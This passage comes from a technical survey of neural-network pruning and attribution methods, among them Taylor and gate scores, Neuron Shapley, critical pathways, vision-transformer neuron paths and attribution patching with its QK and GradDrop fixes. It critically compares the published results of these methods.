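This assumption did little harm for the bird classifier, where normalisation raised the Taylor criterion's correlation over all layers from 0.14 to 0.73. On AlexNet, an older classifier trained on ImageNet, the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.55. The Taylor criterion did worse there than unnormalised weight magnitude, which reached 0.67, and Optimal Brain Damage, which reached 0.72.

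### Squared scores and gates

*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) defined the importance of a parameter w as the squared change in the loss when w is set to 0. The first-order approximation is (g × w)², where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. The second-order approximation is (g × w − ½ × w × HW)², where W is the list of all parameters and H is the row for w in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Squaring serves the same purpose as taking the absolute value.

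To score a whole filter, they multiply its output by a gate z, a constant equal to 1. Setting z to 0 would remove the filter, so the first-order score is (∂E/∂z)², where E is the loss. By the chain rule, ∂E/∂z is the *sum* of activation × gradient over the filter's map. Gates in every layer therefore estimate the change in the loss, in the same unit. In the example, the gates give 8, 1, 4 and 2 before squaring. This order is correct, and it stays correct if layer B's effects shrink.

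This is why the 2019 version could drop the normalisation. Dropping it was also necessary, because Molchanov and colleagues found that the old heuristic failed in networks with skip connections. These connections carry the signal past a block of layers, so a whole layer can be nearly dispensable, and normalisation would hide this.

The correlation depends heavily on the position of the gate. In a ResNet-18, the correlation for the first convolution of each block was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalisation and 0.275 with the gate before it. The drop is probably because batch normalisation rescales each map to a standard spread, so shrinking a map slightly beforehand has almost no effect, while setting it to 0 removes it. The gradient at z = 1 then does not reflect the effect of removal, as also happens under saturation.

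For larger networks trained on ImageNet, they computed the true effect by removing filters one at a time. The table gives Spearman correlations over all layers. The second-order score needed too much memory at this scale.

| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11-BN | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, gate after batch normalisation | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| 2016 Taylor criterion | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |
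| Weight magnitude | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |

Within single layers of ResNet-101, the gate score averaged 0.870. Part of the 0.965 therefore comes from separating important layers from unimportant ones, which is necessary for a global ranking.

### Accuracy and compute after pruning

In the 2019 experiments, Molchanov and colleagues removed 100 filters after every 30 batches of images and kept training the network between removals, for a total of 25 passes through the data. The compute column gives billions of arithmetic operations per image.

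| ResNet-101 | Compute | Parameters (millions) | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 7.80 | 44.7 | 22.63% |
| 75% of filters kept | 4.70 | 31.2 | 22.65% |
| 50% kept | 2.47 | 17.8 | 24.62% |
| 40% kept | 1.76 | 13.6 | 25.84% |

Removing a quarter of the filters barely reduced accuracy. With half the filters left, the network did 68% fewer operations but ran only 1.5 times as fast. Removing 10,000 filters in a single step instead of gradually gave an error of 25.3%, so scores computed once on the intact network become less accurate as filters are removed.

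### Pruning language models

LLM-Pruner brought the Taylor criterion to language models in 2023. As *TriSP* (2026) describes it, the method groups the weights that belong to one attention head or MLP neuron, scores each group, and repairs the pruned model with a small trained adapter. LLM-Pruner must store a gradient for every weight. Its successor, LoRAPrune, derives the scores from the adapter instead, which allowed the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA to be pruned on a single A100 GPU.

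Several recent methods avoid a global ranking or restrict it by hand. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) runs LLM-Pruner with a global ranking but exempts the first three layers and the last one. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) applies the 2019 score to attention heads one layer at a time, recomputing the gradients after each layer. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) ranks heads and MLP channels only within their own layer and type.

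Relevance propagation can replace the gradient. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) used it to score individual weights, then set half of them to 0 without fine-tuning. They compared it with weight magnitude and with Wanda, which multiplies a weight's magnitude by the overall size of the activations it receives. Because earlier work had found global ranking worse for compression, they ranked weights only within each row of a weight matrix. Each cell below gives perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, followed by mean accuracy in percent on seven tasks.

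| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 7.98 / 48.7 | 24.42 / 41.4 | 11.52 / 45.5 | 11.85 / 44.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.48 / 59.7 | 16.13 / 51.3 | 6.94 / 55.9 | 7.14 / 54.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.13 / 63.9 | 206.82 / 38.8 | 9.86 / 57.1 | 9.82 / 55.2 |

Both methods used 128 reference passages. With 8,192 passages, relevance propagation brought TinyLlama's perplexity down to 11.35, slightly better than Wanda, but with 64 times the data. A May 2026 revision dropped "compression" from its title, according to the reference list of *Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026).

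In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) return to ablation. They zero one head at a time, record the rise in loss on a few hundred reasoning problems, and rescale the scores of all heads together into factors from 1 to 10. They then multiply each weight's magnitude by its head's factor to get one ranking for the whole model. MLP weights get the average factor of the heads in their layer.

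On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 10% of weights removed, this method scored 71.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 59.5% for Wanda. With 20% removed, it scored 70.8% against Wanda's 43.9% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, but 65.4% against 72.1% on GSM8K. Wanda's GSM8K score rose by almost 13 points when twice as many weights were removed, which suggests that these comparisons are noisy. Sheth and colleagues attribute the method's limits at 50% sparsity to the coarse MLP scores.

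*Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) still describes magnitude as a strong baseline for removing single weights. But magnitude did badly in the relevance experiments, and worse for whole heads in Mishra's *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026). Removing 40 of the 336 heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model by weight magnitude reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 63% to 1.2%. Ranking the heads by mean ablation instead preserved about half of the original accuracy.

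### Why pruning is weak evidence for an explanation

Wanda's score doesn't depend on the model's output, so it cannot explain why a model chose "Mary" over "John". But it beat relevance propagation in five of the six comparisons above, so a score can work well for pruning without explaining predictions.

Pruning depends on which units rank lowest, while an explanation depends on which rank highest. If half the weights are removed, the order of the remaining weights doesn't affect the pruned model. The lowest-ranked units may also be easier to find. In the 2016 study, Molchanov and colleagues found that among the lowest-scoring 10% of filters, the Taylor score followed activation much more closely than gradient, so mostly inactive filters were easy to spot.

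Pruning scores are also averages over many inputs. A filter that matters only for one rare breed of dog may have a low average score but still decide the label of a particular photograph. Taking absolute values or squares removes the sign, so a unit that supports the right answer can score the same as one that opposes it. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested pruning methods on 24 datasets in *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* and found that performance depended heavily on the texts used for scoring.

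Fine-tuning can repair a poor selection. Pruning cut VGG-16 from 31 to 8 billion operations, and five more passes through the training data then raised its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet from 77.8% to 84.5%, compared with 89.3% for the original network. On AlexNet, random pruning with fine-tuning came within 4 points of the Taylor criterion at equal compute. In a stricter control from the 2019 study, Taylor pruning of ResNet-20, a small classifier, gave 89.8% accuracy with about 35% of the filters left in the pruned layers. Training the same slimmed-down network from scratch gave 88.2%, so much of the benefit came from how many filters each layer kept, and less from which filters were chosen.

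A ranking's failure is more informative when the pruned model isn't fine-tuned. Mishra ranked heads by their effect on the loss over both the final answer and the reasoning before it. Since the reasoning usually states the answer already, the loss on the answer is close to 0 and provides almost no signal. On two 1.5-billion-parameter models, pruning by the answer loss reduced accuracy by 27.6 and 32.2 points more than pruning by the reasoning loss; results on two 7-billion-parameter models were inconclusive. Even exact scores for single units can be misleading when many units are removed at once. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons, the neurons' separately measured effects added up to a decrease in loss, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them.

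Pruning comes closer to explaining a model when all the reference inputs pose one task and the researcher removes units until the model fails at it. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues did this for indirect object identification (IOI) in the language model OPT-125M. The model could still do the task with fewer weights when they were chosen by relevance propagation than when they were chosen by the gradient. Both methods worked better with a global ranking than with the row-wise ranking used for compression. None of the methods they tried on whole attention heads found a small set of heads that could do the task.

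## Scoring units jointly across layers in image models

Scores measured one unit at a time can miss units that matter only together. In Mishra's language models, the separate effects of 100 neurons usually failed to predict the effect of removing them all together. In an image classifier, two redundant filters each score zero when removed alone. Several methods for image models try to fix this by scoring sets of units, or by ranking units from all layers in one list.

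### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat every filter in a network as a player in a cooperative game. The players earn a joint payoff V, such as the network's accuracy, and the Shapley value, a rule from 1950s game theory, divides it among them. V(S) is the accuracy when the filters in the set S are intact and all others are mean-ablated, with no retraining. In a network of N filters, the score of filter i is

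φᵢ = (1/N) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. Each bracket is the gain from adding filter i to S. C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size, so small and large sets carry equal weight overall.

For example, take a network with two filters, A and B:

| Intact filters | Accuracy if either filter is enough | Accuracy if the network needs both |
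|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If either filter is enough on its own, adding A gains 0.9 when B is missing and 0 when B is present. A's Shapley value is the average, 0.45, and B's is the same. Removing one filter at a time would give both a score of 0. If the network needs both filters, adding A gains 0 when B is missing and 0.9 when B is present, so each filter again gets 0.45, whereas single removal would give each 0.9. The Shapley values have the right total in both cases, but they don't distinguish redundant filters from filters that depend on each other.

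A filter's Shapley value can also be defined as its average gain in accuracy over all the orders in which the filters could be switched on one at a time. Within one order, each gain starts from the accuracy that the previous filter left, so the gains add up to V(all filters) − V(none). The averages therefore have the same total, whichever layers the filters belong to. In the toy network with x = 2, using the output as the payoff and baseline values for missing units, the Shapley values are ⅔ for h1, −⅓ for h2 and ⅔ for g. These add up to 1, the actual change in the output, while the conductances of the same units add up to 2.

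Ghorbani and Zou also show that this is the only rule that divides the payoff and meets three conditions: a filter that never changes V gets zero, interchangeable filters get equal scores, and scores for a sum of two metrics are the sums of the separate scores. They give the total of the scores as V(all filters), without subtracting the accuracy that remains when every filter is ablated. This remaining accuracy is negligible with 1,000 classes but not with two.

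### Sampling and early stopping

Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier in the main experiment, has 17,216 filters, and the number of possible subsets has more than 5,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the averages by sampling:

1. Draw a random order of the filters. Starting from the intact network, ablate them one by one and credit each filter with the drop in accuracy on a random batch of 128 images.
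2. Stop once accuracy falls below a threshold, and count the remaining filters in that order as contributing 0. Ablating about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to break it, so this skips roughly 90% of the evaluations.
3. Update each filter's average and a confidence interval around it. Continue sampling only those filters whose interval still contains the 100th-largest average, and finish when there are none left.

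The third step borrows from multi-armed bandit algorithms, which direct samples to the options whose ranking is still uncertain. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this step needed 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. As a small side effect, early stopping leaves the accuracy below the threshold unassigned, so the estimated scores add up to less than the full total.

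The Inception-v3 run took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou count about 4.5 × 10⁷ forward passes and describe this as nearly the same amount of computation as conductance, which took 19 hours and 4.6 × 10⁷ gradient computations. But they computed conductance separately for each filter. The shortcut Shrikumar and colleagues published two years earlier computes it for all the filters together, which takes about 5,000 backward passes for 100 images and 50 steps, roughly 9,000 times fewer.

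### Thirty filters out of 17,216

Ablating the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's test accuracy from 74% to 38%. Ablating 20 lowered it to 8%, and ablating 30 lowered it to chance. Ablating 20 random filters had no effect. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, it took about twice as many ablations to lower accuracy by the same amount.

This comparison favours Neuron Shapley because its scores measure drops in accuracy under mean ablation, which is also what the test measures. The conductance scores were averaged over only 100 images and described shares of a class score. A fairer control is to rank filters by the drop in V when each is removed alone. Ghorbani and Zou ran this control with V set to the recall of a single class, for four classes including zebras and carousels. Removing filters in order of Shapley value damaged recognition of the class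 more than removing them in order of their individual drops, which is direct evidence that interactions between filters matter.

The 100 highest-ranked filters for overall accuracy tended to be in early layers, which every later computation depends on. A high score for an early filter shows that the network's accuracy depends on it, but does little to explain why the network classified a particular photograph as a zebra. Filters that mattered for one class but not for overall accuracy were more common in deeper layers.

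Negative scores were useful too. A SqueezeNet trained to detect gender from faces correctly classified only 54.7% of the Black women in a balanced test set. Ablating the filters with the most negative scores on that set raised this to 81.9% and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Ablating 105 filters chosen by conductance raised the average to only 88.7%.

### Critical pathways

A critical pathway is a small set of neurons, spread over all layers, that carries the information behind a network's response to a single image. Earlier researchers looked for pathways by pruning, searching for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the output when all others are set to 0. On VGG-16, they could discard about 87% of the neurons for an image and keep the prediction.

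*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that this search can select neurons that had no part in the original response. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − a) outputs 0 if a = 3 on the image, so it is "dead". If pruning sets a to 0, the neuron's output becomes 1, and it may help reproduce the network's original answer. This resembles what Li and Janson call spoofing, because the ablation creates a signal that the image did not produce.

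To show how many dead neurons pruning can keep, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad pruning algorithm. It repeatedly removes the live neuron with the smallest |activation × gradient| and never removes a dead one. When they ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons, about 69% of those kept had been dead in the intact network. Distillation guided routing, a published method, learns a gate for each neuron. When its gates started at 1, about 8% of the neurons it kept were dead. Its pathways drifted further from the original ones when the gates started at random values.

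They instead score the neurons in the intact network and keep the highest-scoring ones. One version uses |activation × gradient|, which takes a single pass. The other applies integrated gradients to a layer's activations, with a baseline of 0 and 50 steps. Both give a dead neuron a score of 0.

Khakzar and colleagues rank the neurons of all layers in one list. For integrated gradients, they justify this by completeness, which means that the scores in each layer add up to the effect of setting that layer to 0. But individual scores depend on layer size. VGG-16 has 3.2 million activations in its first layer and 4,096 in its last hidden layer, so if both layers had the same total, the average score would be 784 times smaller in the first. The single-pass score avoids this problem because it estimates the effect of removing one neuron in any layer, although the estimate is less reliable far from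 the output. The two scores chose increasingly similar neurons towards the final layers.

The main tests evaluate a pathway by the pixels it marks as important. Khakzar and colleagues hold every neuron outside the pathway at its original value and use the gradient through the remaining neurons as a map of important pixels. In one test they delete the highest-scoring pixels, retrain the classifier and measure how much accuracy it loses. Their maps did much better than the same two scores applied directly to pixels, and about as well as Grad-CAM, an established method for making heatmaps. The selected neurons therefore respond to relevant parts of the image. These tests don't show that the pathway could produce the prediction without the other neurons' original values.

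### Neuron paths in vision transformers

*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores sets of neurons jointly in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as tokens. A neuron path consists of one MLP neuron from each layer, chosen to have a large joint influence on the probability of the correct label.

They began by ranking single neurons in ViT-B-16 and MAE-B-16, two models with almost the same architecture but different pretraining. The top neurons had nearly opposite distributions over the layers in the two models. They argue from this that single-neuron rankings miss layers through which information must pass. The argument is weak for a transformer, because the residual stream can carry information past any MLP layer.

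Let w₁ to w_N be the activations of the chosen neurons, and let F be the probability of the correct label when these neurons have the values αw₁ to αw_N. The joint attribution score is

JAS = Σₙ wₙ × ∫₀¹ Σₗ (∂F/∂wₗ) dα.

As printed, the formula multiplies every activation by every gradient. If it paired each activation with its own gradient, it would equal the drop in F when all the chosen neurons are set to 0 together. For example, take two neurons with activations 3 and 1 and constant gradients 0.1 and −0.1. Setting both to 0 lowers F by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, but the printed formula gives (3 + 1) × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 1.0086 for ViT-L-32, a larger model. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the experiments probably used the formula as printed.

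The score also doesn't measure whether one neuron on the path affects the next, because it sets all their values independently. Influence Pattern, an older method used for comparison, does measure this by multiplying the derivatives from each chosen neuron to the next.

ViT-B-16 has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, so there are about 7 × 10⁴¹ possible paths that take one neuron from each layer. Wang and colleagues search greedily. They score each neuron in the first layer alone and keep the best. In each later layer, they score every neuron together with those already chosen and again keep the best. This reduces the search to 36,864 candidate sets. At 20 integration steps per set, scoring them separately would take 737,280 forward and backward passes for one image. The experiments used ImageNet's validation set and took 10 to 20 hours each on A40 GPUs, so the code presumably scores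 many candidates in one pass.

They tested the paths by setting the chosen neurons to 0 (removal) or doubling their activations (enhancement). The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. "Activation" means the most active neuron in each layer.

| Model | Test | Activation | Influence Pattern | Neuron path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | Removal | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| | Enhancement | −0.33 | +0.46 | +2.04 |
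| ViT-B-32 | Removal | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| | Enhancement | −0.45 | +0.83 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L-32 | Removal | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| | Enhancement | −0.86 | +1.12 | +5.02 |
| MAE-B-16 | Removal | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |
| | Enhancement | −1.00 | +4.15 | +7.28 |

Neuron paths had the largest effect in every row. A loss of 2.4 points from 12 of 36,864 neurons is notable, and MAE-B-16 lost 26.5 points. Yet MAE-B-16 had by far the smallest joint attribution score, 0.0095 compared with 0.4078 for ViT-B-16, so the score does not predict the size of the effect across models.

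The gains from enhancement are less impressive than they look. The search requires the correct label because it selects neurons that raise that label's probability, so doubling those neurons unsurprisingly helps. The comparison also lacks a control path made of the best neuron in each layer when neurons are scored individually. Without it, we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from joint scoring.

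A pruning test has a similar flaw. For each class, Wang and colleagues identified important neurons on 40 images, set others to 0 and measured accuracy on 10 more images of that class. They report 67.7% accuracy, compared with 9.96% for a pruning method called ViT-Slim. But they ran each test image through a network pruned for its own class, so the choice of network contained information about the correct class.

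Greedy search can also miss the best path. Suppose neuron A in the first layer scores 0.1 alone, while neuron B in the same layer scores 0 alone but 0.5 together with neuron C in the second layer. The search picks A and never tries B with C. Because it allows only one neuron per layer, the search can also miss two redundant neurons in the same layer, since removing just one of them has no effect. Wang and colleagues list the exclusion of attention heads from the search as a limitation.

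### Hidden contributions in ResNet-50

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, compute each unit's share of the output in every layer, then look for groups of channels that act together. A channel is the map that one filter produces. They extend integrated gradients to the hidden layers by changing the image along a straight line and using the activations that result. This is conductance in the form derived by Shrikumar and colleagues. Melander and colleagues prefer it to a straight line through the layer's own activations because it also shows how much of a unit's contribution came from each pixel.

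They applied integrated gradients with ten steps to the 16 blocks of ResNet-50 on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, using the logit of the top class as the metric. They then summed over the positions in each map to get one contribution per channel.

At every depth, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and the concentration increased towards the output. Concentration was measured with the Hoyer index, which is 0 if all channels have equal values and 1 if only one channel is nonzero. Contributions also became more varied between classes. When they were averaged over the images of each class, capturing 95% of the variance took more principal components in later layers, and more than it took for activations.

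In early layers, a channel with large positive contributions at some positions also tended to have large negative ones at others. This correlation weakened in later layers, where a channel was more likely to act mainly for or mainly against the chosen class. Strong positive and negative contributions can therefore cancel in an early channel's total. A channel that contributes +5 at one position and −4 at another has a total of +1, the same as a channel whose only contribution is +1 at a single position.

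Activations do not show these signs, and in the late layers of ViT-B, a vision transformer, they were misleading about what drives a class. When Melander and colleagues ablated the parts of the residual stream whose activations were associated with a class, the model lost more accuracy on other classes than on that class.

To find groups, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's positive contributions, without class labels. The autoencoder expresses the contributions for each image as a combination of a few "modes", which are weighted sets of channels. They then picked the modes that correlated best with a class and ablated or kept only their top channels. For black widow spiders, ablating 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the class and left other classes largely intact. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise little besides black widows.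 Across all classes, modes based on contributions needed fewer channels than modes based on activations to remove a class completely.

This test supports using contributions instead of activations, but it doesn't show whether the grouping helps. In the ablation comparison, Melander and colleagues did not include a ranking of channels by their average contribution to a class, which would need no autoencoder.

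The method also works less well on transformers. The contributions of MLP neurons or attention heads are incomplete because of the residual stream. Ablating a whole MLP or attention layer in ViT-B lowered performance by only about 10%, and ablating selected modes had weaker effects than in ResNet-50.

### Cost, totals and tests

| Method | Reported cost | What the scores sum to | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
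| Neuron Shapley | 21 hours on 100 machines for one ranking of Inception-v3's filters | Accuracy of the intact network minus accuracy with all filters ablated, once for the whole network | Accuracy after ablating the top filters |
| Critical pathways | 1 pass or 50 steps per image | With integrated gradients, the effect of setting a layer to 0, once per layer | Quality of the pixel maps derived from the pathway |
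| Neuron paths | 10–20 hours per experiment on A40 GPUs | No total, since one score describes a whole set | Accuracy after zeroing or doubling the path |
| ResNet-50 contributions | 4.1 hours on one GPU for 50,000 images, plus 3–7 minutes per layer to train the autoencoder | Change in the top logit, once per layer | Accuracy on the chosen class and on others after ablating or keeping a mode's channels |

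The tests use different networks and different kinds of ablation, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Neuron Shapley has the strongest evidence that interactions matter, because it beat single-filter removal under the same metric. It is also the only one of the four methods that divides a single total among units from all layers.

The gradient-based contributions are much easier to extend to large models than Shapley sampling, which needs a separate evaluation for each removal. Melander and colleagues timed them on Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.44 billion parameters, but did not analyse the resulting scores. A 128-token input took about 8 seconds with ten steps, or 0.72 seconds with a single gradient. For Shapley sampling, ablating 10% of the filters was enough to break Inception-v3. If the same fraction applied to Chinchilla 70B's 2.7 billion neuron nodes, one random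 order of removals would require 270 million forward passes, which would take more than eight years at one pass per second. Random subsets are therefore more practical in language models as a check on faster estimates.

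## Attribution patching on a 12-billion-parameter language model

Patching all 2.7 billion neuron nodes of a Chinchilla 70B prompt one at a time is impractical, but attribution patching (AtP) scores them all at once with the first-order estimate. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda described it as a fast but flawed way to find candidates for exact patching. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested it on language models with up to 12 billion parameters. They found two situations in which AtP badly underestimates a node's effect, added a fix for each, and called the corrected method AtP*.

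AtP uses two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so a 100-token prompt gives 120,000 combinations of head and position. Nanda estimates that AtP scores them about 30,000 times faster than patching each one would.

### Ranking first, patching afterwards

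AtP serves as a filter. Researchers rank the nodes by the absolute value of their estimates, then patch them exactly in that order until the compute budget runs out. Kramár and colleagues call this exact patching verification. Verification reveals an overestimate after one wasted forward pass, but an important node that AtP underestimates may end up at rank 500 million, where verification never reaches it. False negatives are therefore much worse than false positives, and a correction that inflates some scores can still be worthwhile if it moves important nodes up the list.

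Nanda's original version runs in the restoring direction and takes the gradient on the contrast prompt. On indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, it agreed well with exact patching for the outputs, queries, keys and values of attention heads, and for most whole layers. It agreed poorly for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream as a whole.

Nanda attributes much of the trouble with the residual stream to LayerNorm, which rescales the stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. Suppose a two-dimensional stream changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The rescaled result is (0, 1), but the linear approximation gives (1, 1). Treating the scaling factor as a constant gives the right answer here, but it can make the approximation worse for small changes. If (1, 0) becomes (1.1, 0), rescaling should return it to (1, 0). The ordinary gradient predicts this correctly, while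 a constant factor gives (1.1, 0). Heads and neurons usually change the stream only slightly, so Kramár and colleagues used the ordinary gradient for them.

### Saturated attention

A query or key affects the output only through the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights. Suppose we replace one key and leave the rest of the head alone. If s is that key's score and R is the sum of the exponentials of the other scores, its weight is

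eˢ / (eˢ + R) = σ(s − ln R), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ is called a sigmoid. It is close to 0 for very negative inputs, close to 1 for large positive ones, and steep only in between. Say the input z is 8 on the clean prompt and −8 after patching:

- The clean weight is σ(8) = 0.9997 and the patched weight is σ(−8) = 0.0003, so the weight falls by 0.999.
- The gradient at z = 8 is σ(8) × (1 − σ(8)) = 0.000335. Multiplied by the change of 16, it predicts a fall of 0.005.

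The head has stopped attending to the token altogether, yet the estimate is almost 200 times too small. Overestimates are less harmful because verification corrects them. If z moves from 0 to 8, for example, the gradient predicts that the weight will rise by 2, but it rises by only 0.5, so the node is ranked too high until it is verified.

Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives among queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. Their repair, the QK fix, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, they combine the query from the contrast prompt with the keys from the clean prompt, compute the new weights, and score the query as

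Σₖ (clean weight on k − patched weight on k) × gradient of the metric with respect to that weight,

where k runs over the positions the query can attend to. If the gradient with respect to the weight in the example is 2, and the other weights don't affect the metric, the score rises from 0.01 to 2.00.

Keys take more work, because every later position can attend to a given key. With T tokens, replacing each of T keys changes the weights for up to T queries, and each query has up to T weights, so the obvious method needs on the order of T³ operations per head. But changing a single score leaves the other weights in the same proportions. Suppose a query's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and replacing the first key raises its weight to 0.75. The other two weights must now sum to 0.25 and stay in the ratio 3:2, so they become 0.15 and 0.10. One number per query and key therefore determines the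 whole change, which reduces the work to the order of T² operations per head.

Applying the QK fix to all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes, but it doesn't help with nonlinearities further downstream. MLP neurons have a similar problem with their own activation function. Kramár and colleagues avoid it by scoring each neuron's output after that function. This choice doesn't change the result of exact patching.

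### Direct and total effects

AtP can also miss a node when its effects on the output cancel. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a component's effects by the path they take. The *direct effect* is the change in the model's output when we replace a component's output but hold all other components at their original values, so that the change travels only along the residual stream. The *total effect*, which activation patching measures, also includes the reactions of later layers. The *indirect effect* is the part that passes through those layers.

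Suppose a node has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, so its total effect is 1. If the linear approximation overestimates the magnitude of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

Opposing effects of this kind are common in language models because later layers often compensate for a missing component, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce the logit of the most likely token, reduced it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit.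 Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 small has backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause.

Compensation of 70% is not enough to hide a node. With a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −7, the same 10% error gives an estimate of 2.3 instead of 3. The estimate is badly wrong only when the two effects nearly cancel. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) suggests that this will happen on some prompts. Rushing and Nanda replaced single heads in several model families, including the Pythia models that Kramár and colleagues used, and found that the amount of repair varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

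LayerNorm alone may account for 30% of this repair. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, and one head directly contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If the removal also reduces the norm of the residual stream by about 2%, LayerNorm scales the remaining logit up by 2%, to 14.79. The logit has then dropped by only 0.21, although no other component has changed its output.

Self-repair can lead to a false negative, depending on how the later component reacts. If it responds smoothly to small changes, the gradient includes its opposing effect, which can cancel the original component's direct effect. If it is a backup that switches on only after a large change, the gradient doesn't include it, and AtP scores the original component as if there were no backup. Nanda noticed this with the backup heads in GPT-2 small and considers it partly an advantage, since AtP then identifies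 a head that matters in the intact model even though exact patching shows little effect.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposing effects even without ablation. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between the two layers' contributions averages about −0.2, where 0 would mean they are unrelated and −1 that they point in opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction in response. They did not study Pythia. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show the pattern, so cancellation may be a bigger problem in some families than in others.

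### GradDrop

To disrupt the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to 0. This method, GradDrop, works as follows in a model with L layers:

1. Block the gradient at layer 1 and compute the first-order estimate for every node.
2. Repeat for each of the other layers.
3. For each node, add up the absolute values of its L estimates and divide by L − 1.

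The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the node's own layer removes its whole effect, leaving L − 1 informative estimates. If blocking any other layer doesn't change the node's estimated effect, these estimates all equal the ordinary one, and the score stays the same.

Suppose the node with a direct effect of 10 and an estimated indirect effect of −9.9 has its indirect effect pass through a single later layer in a 36-layer model. Blocking that layer gives 10, blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 0 + 34 × 0.1) / 35 = 0.38. This is still well below the true effect of 1, but it is almost four times the original estimate of 0.1, so verification is more likely to reach the node.

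GradDrop needs L extra backward passes for a model with L layers, or the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 if it reuses intermediate results. With reuse, a 36-layer model needs the equivalent of 18.5 extra backward passes, which take about as much compute as 37 forward passes. This is trivial compared with the compute needed to patch millions of neurons, but noticeable if the aim is to find only the top ten.

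The evidence that cancellation caused the false negatives is good but limited. Kramár and colleagues highlight three of the neurons whose ranks GradDrop improved most. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 for nodes that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes, which GradDrop can also separate if they pass through different layers. Kramár and colleagues recommend leaving GradDrop out when scoring connections between nodes, because that already separates the routes.

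Both fixes deal with particular causes of error. Later methods are more general. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) estimates the quadratic part of the error, and relevance patching replaces the gradient.

### Tests on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues ran their tests on four models from Pythia, an open family of language models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They used two sets of nodes. The neuron setting has one node for each MLP neuron at each position. The attention setting has four nodes for each head at each position: its query, key and value, and its output before the output matrix. The metric was the log probability of the correct next token.

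To know which nodes a method had missed, they needed the exact effects, which are expensive to measure. Many of the tests therefore used a single prompt pair:

| Test | Clean prompt and answer | Contrast |
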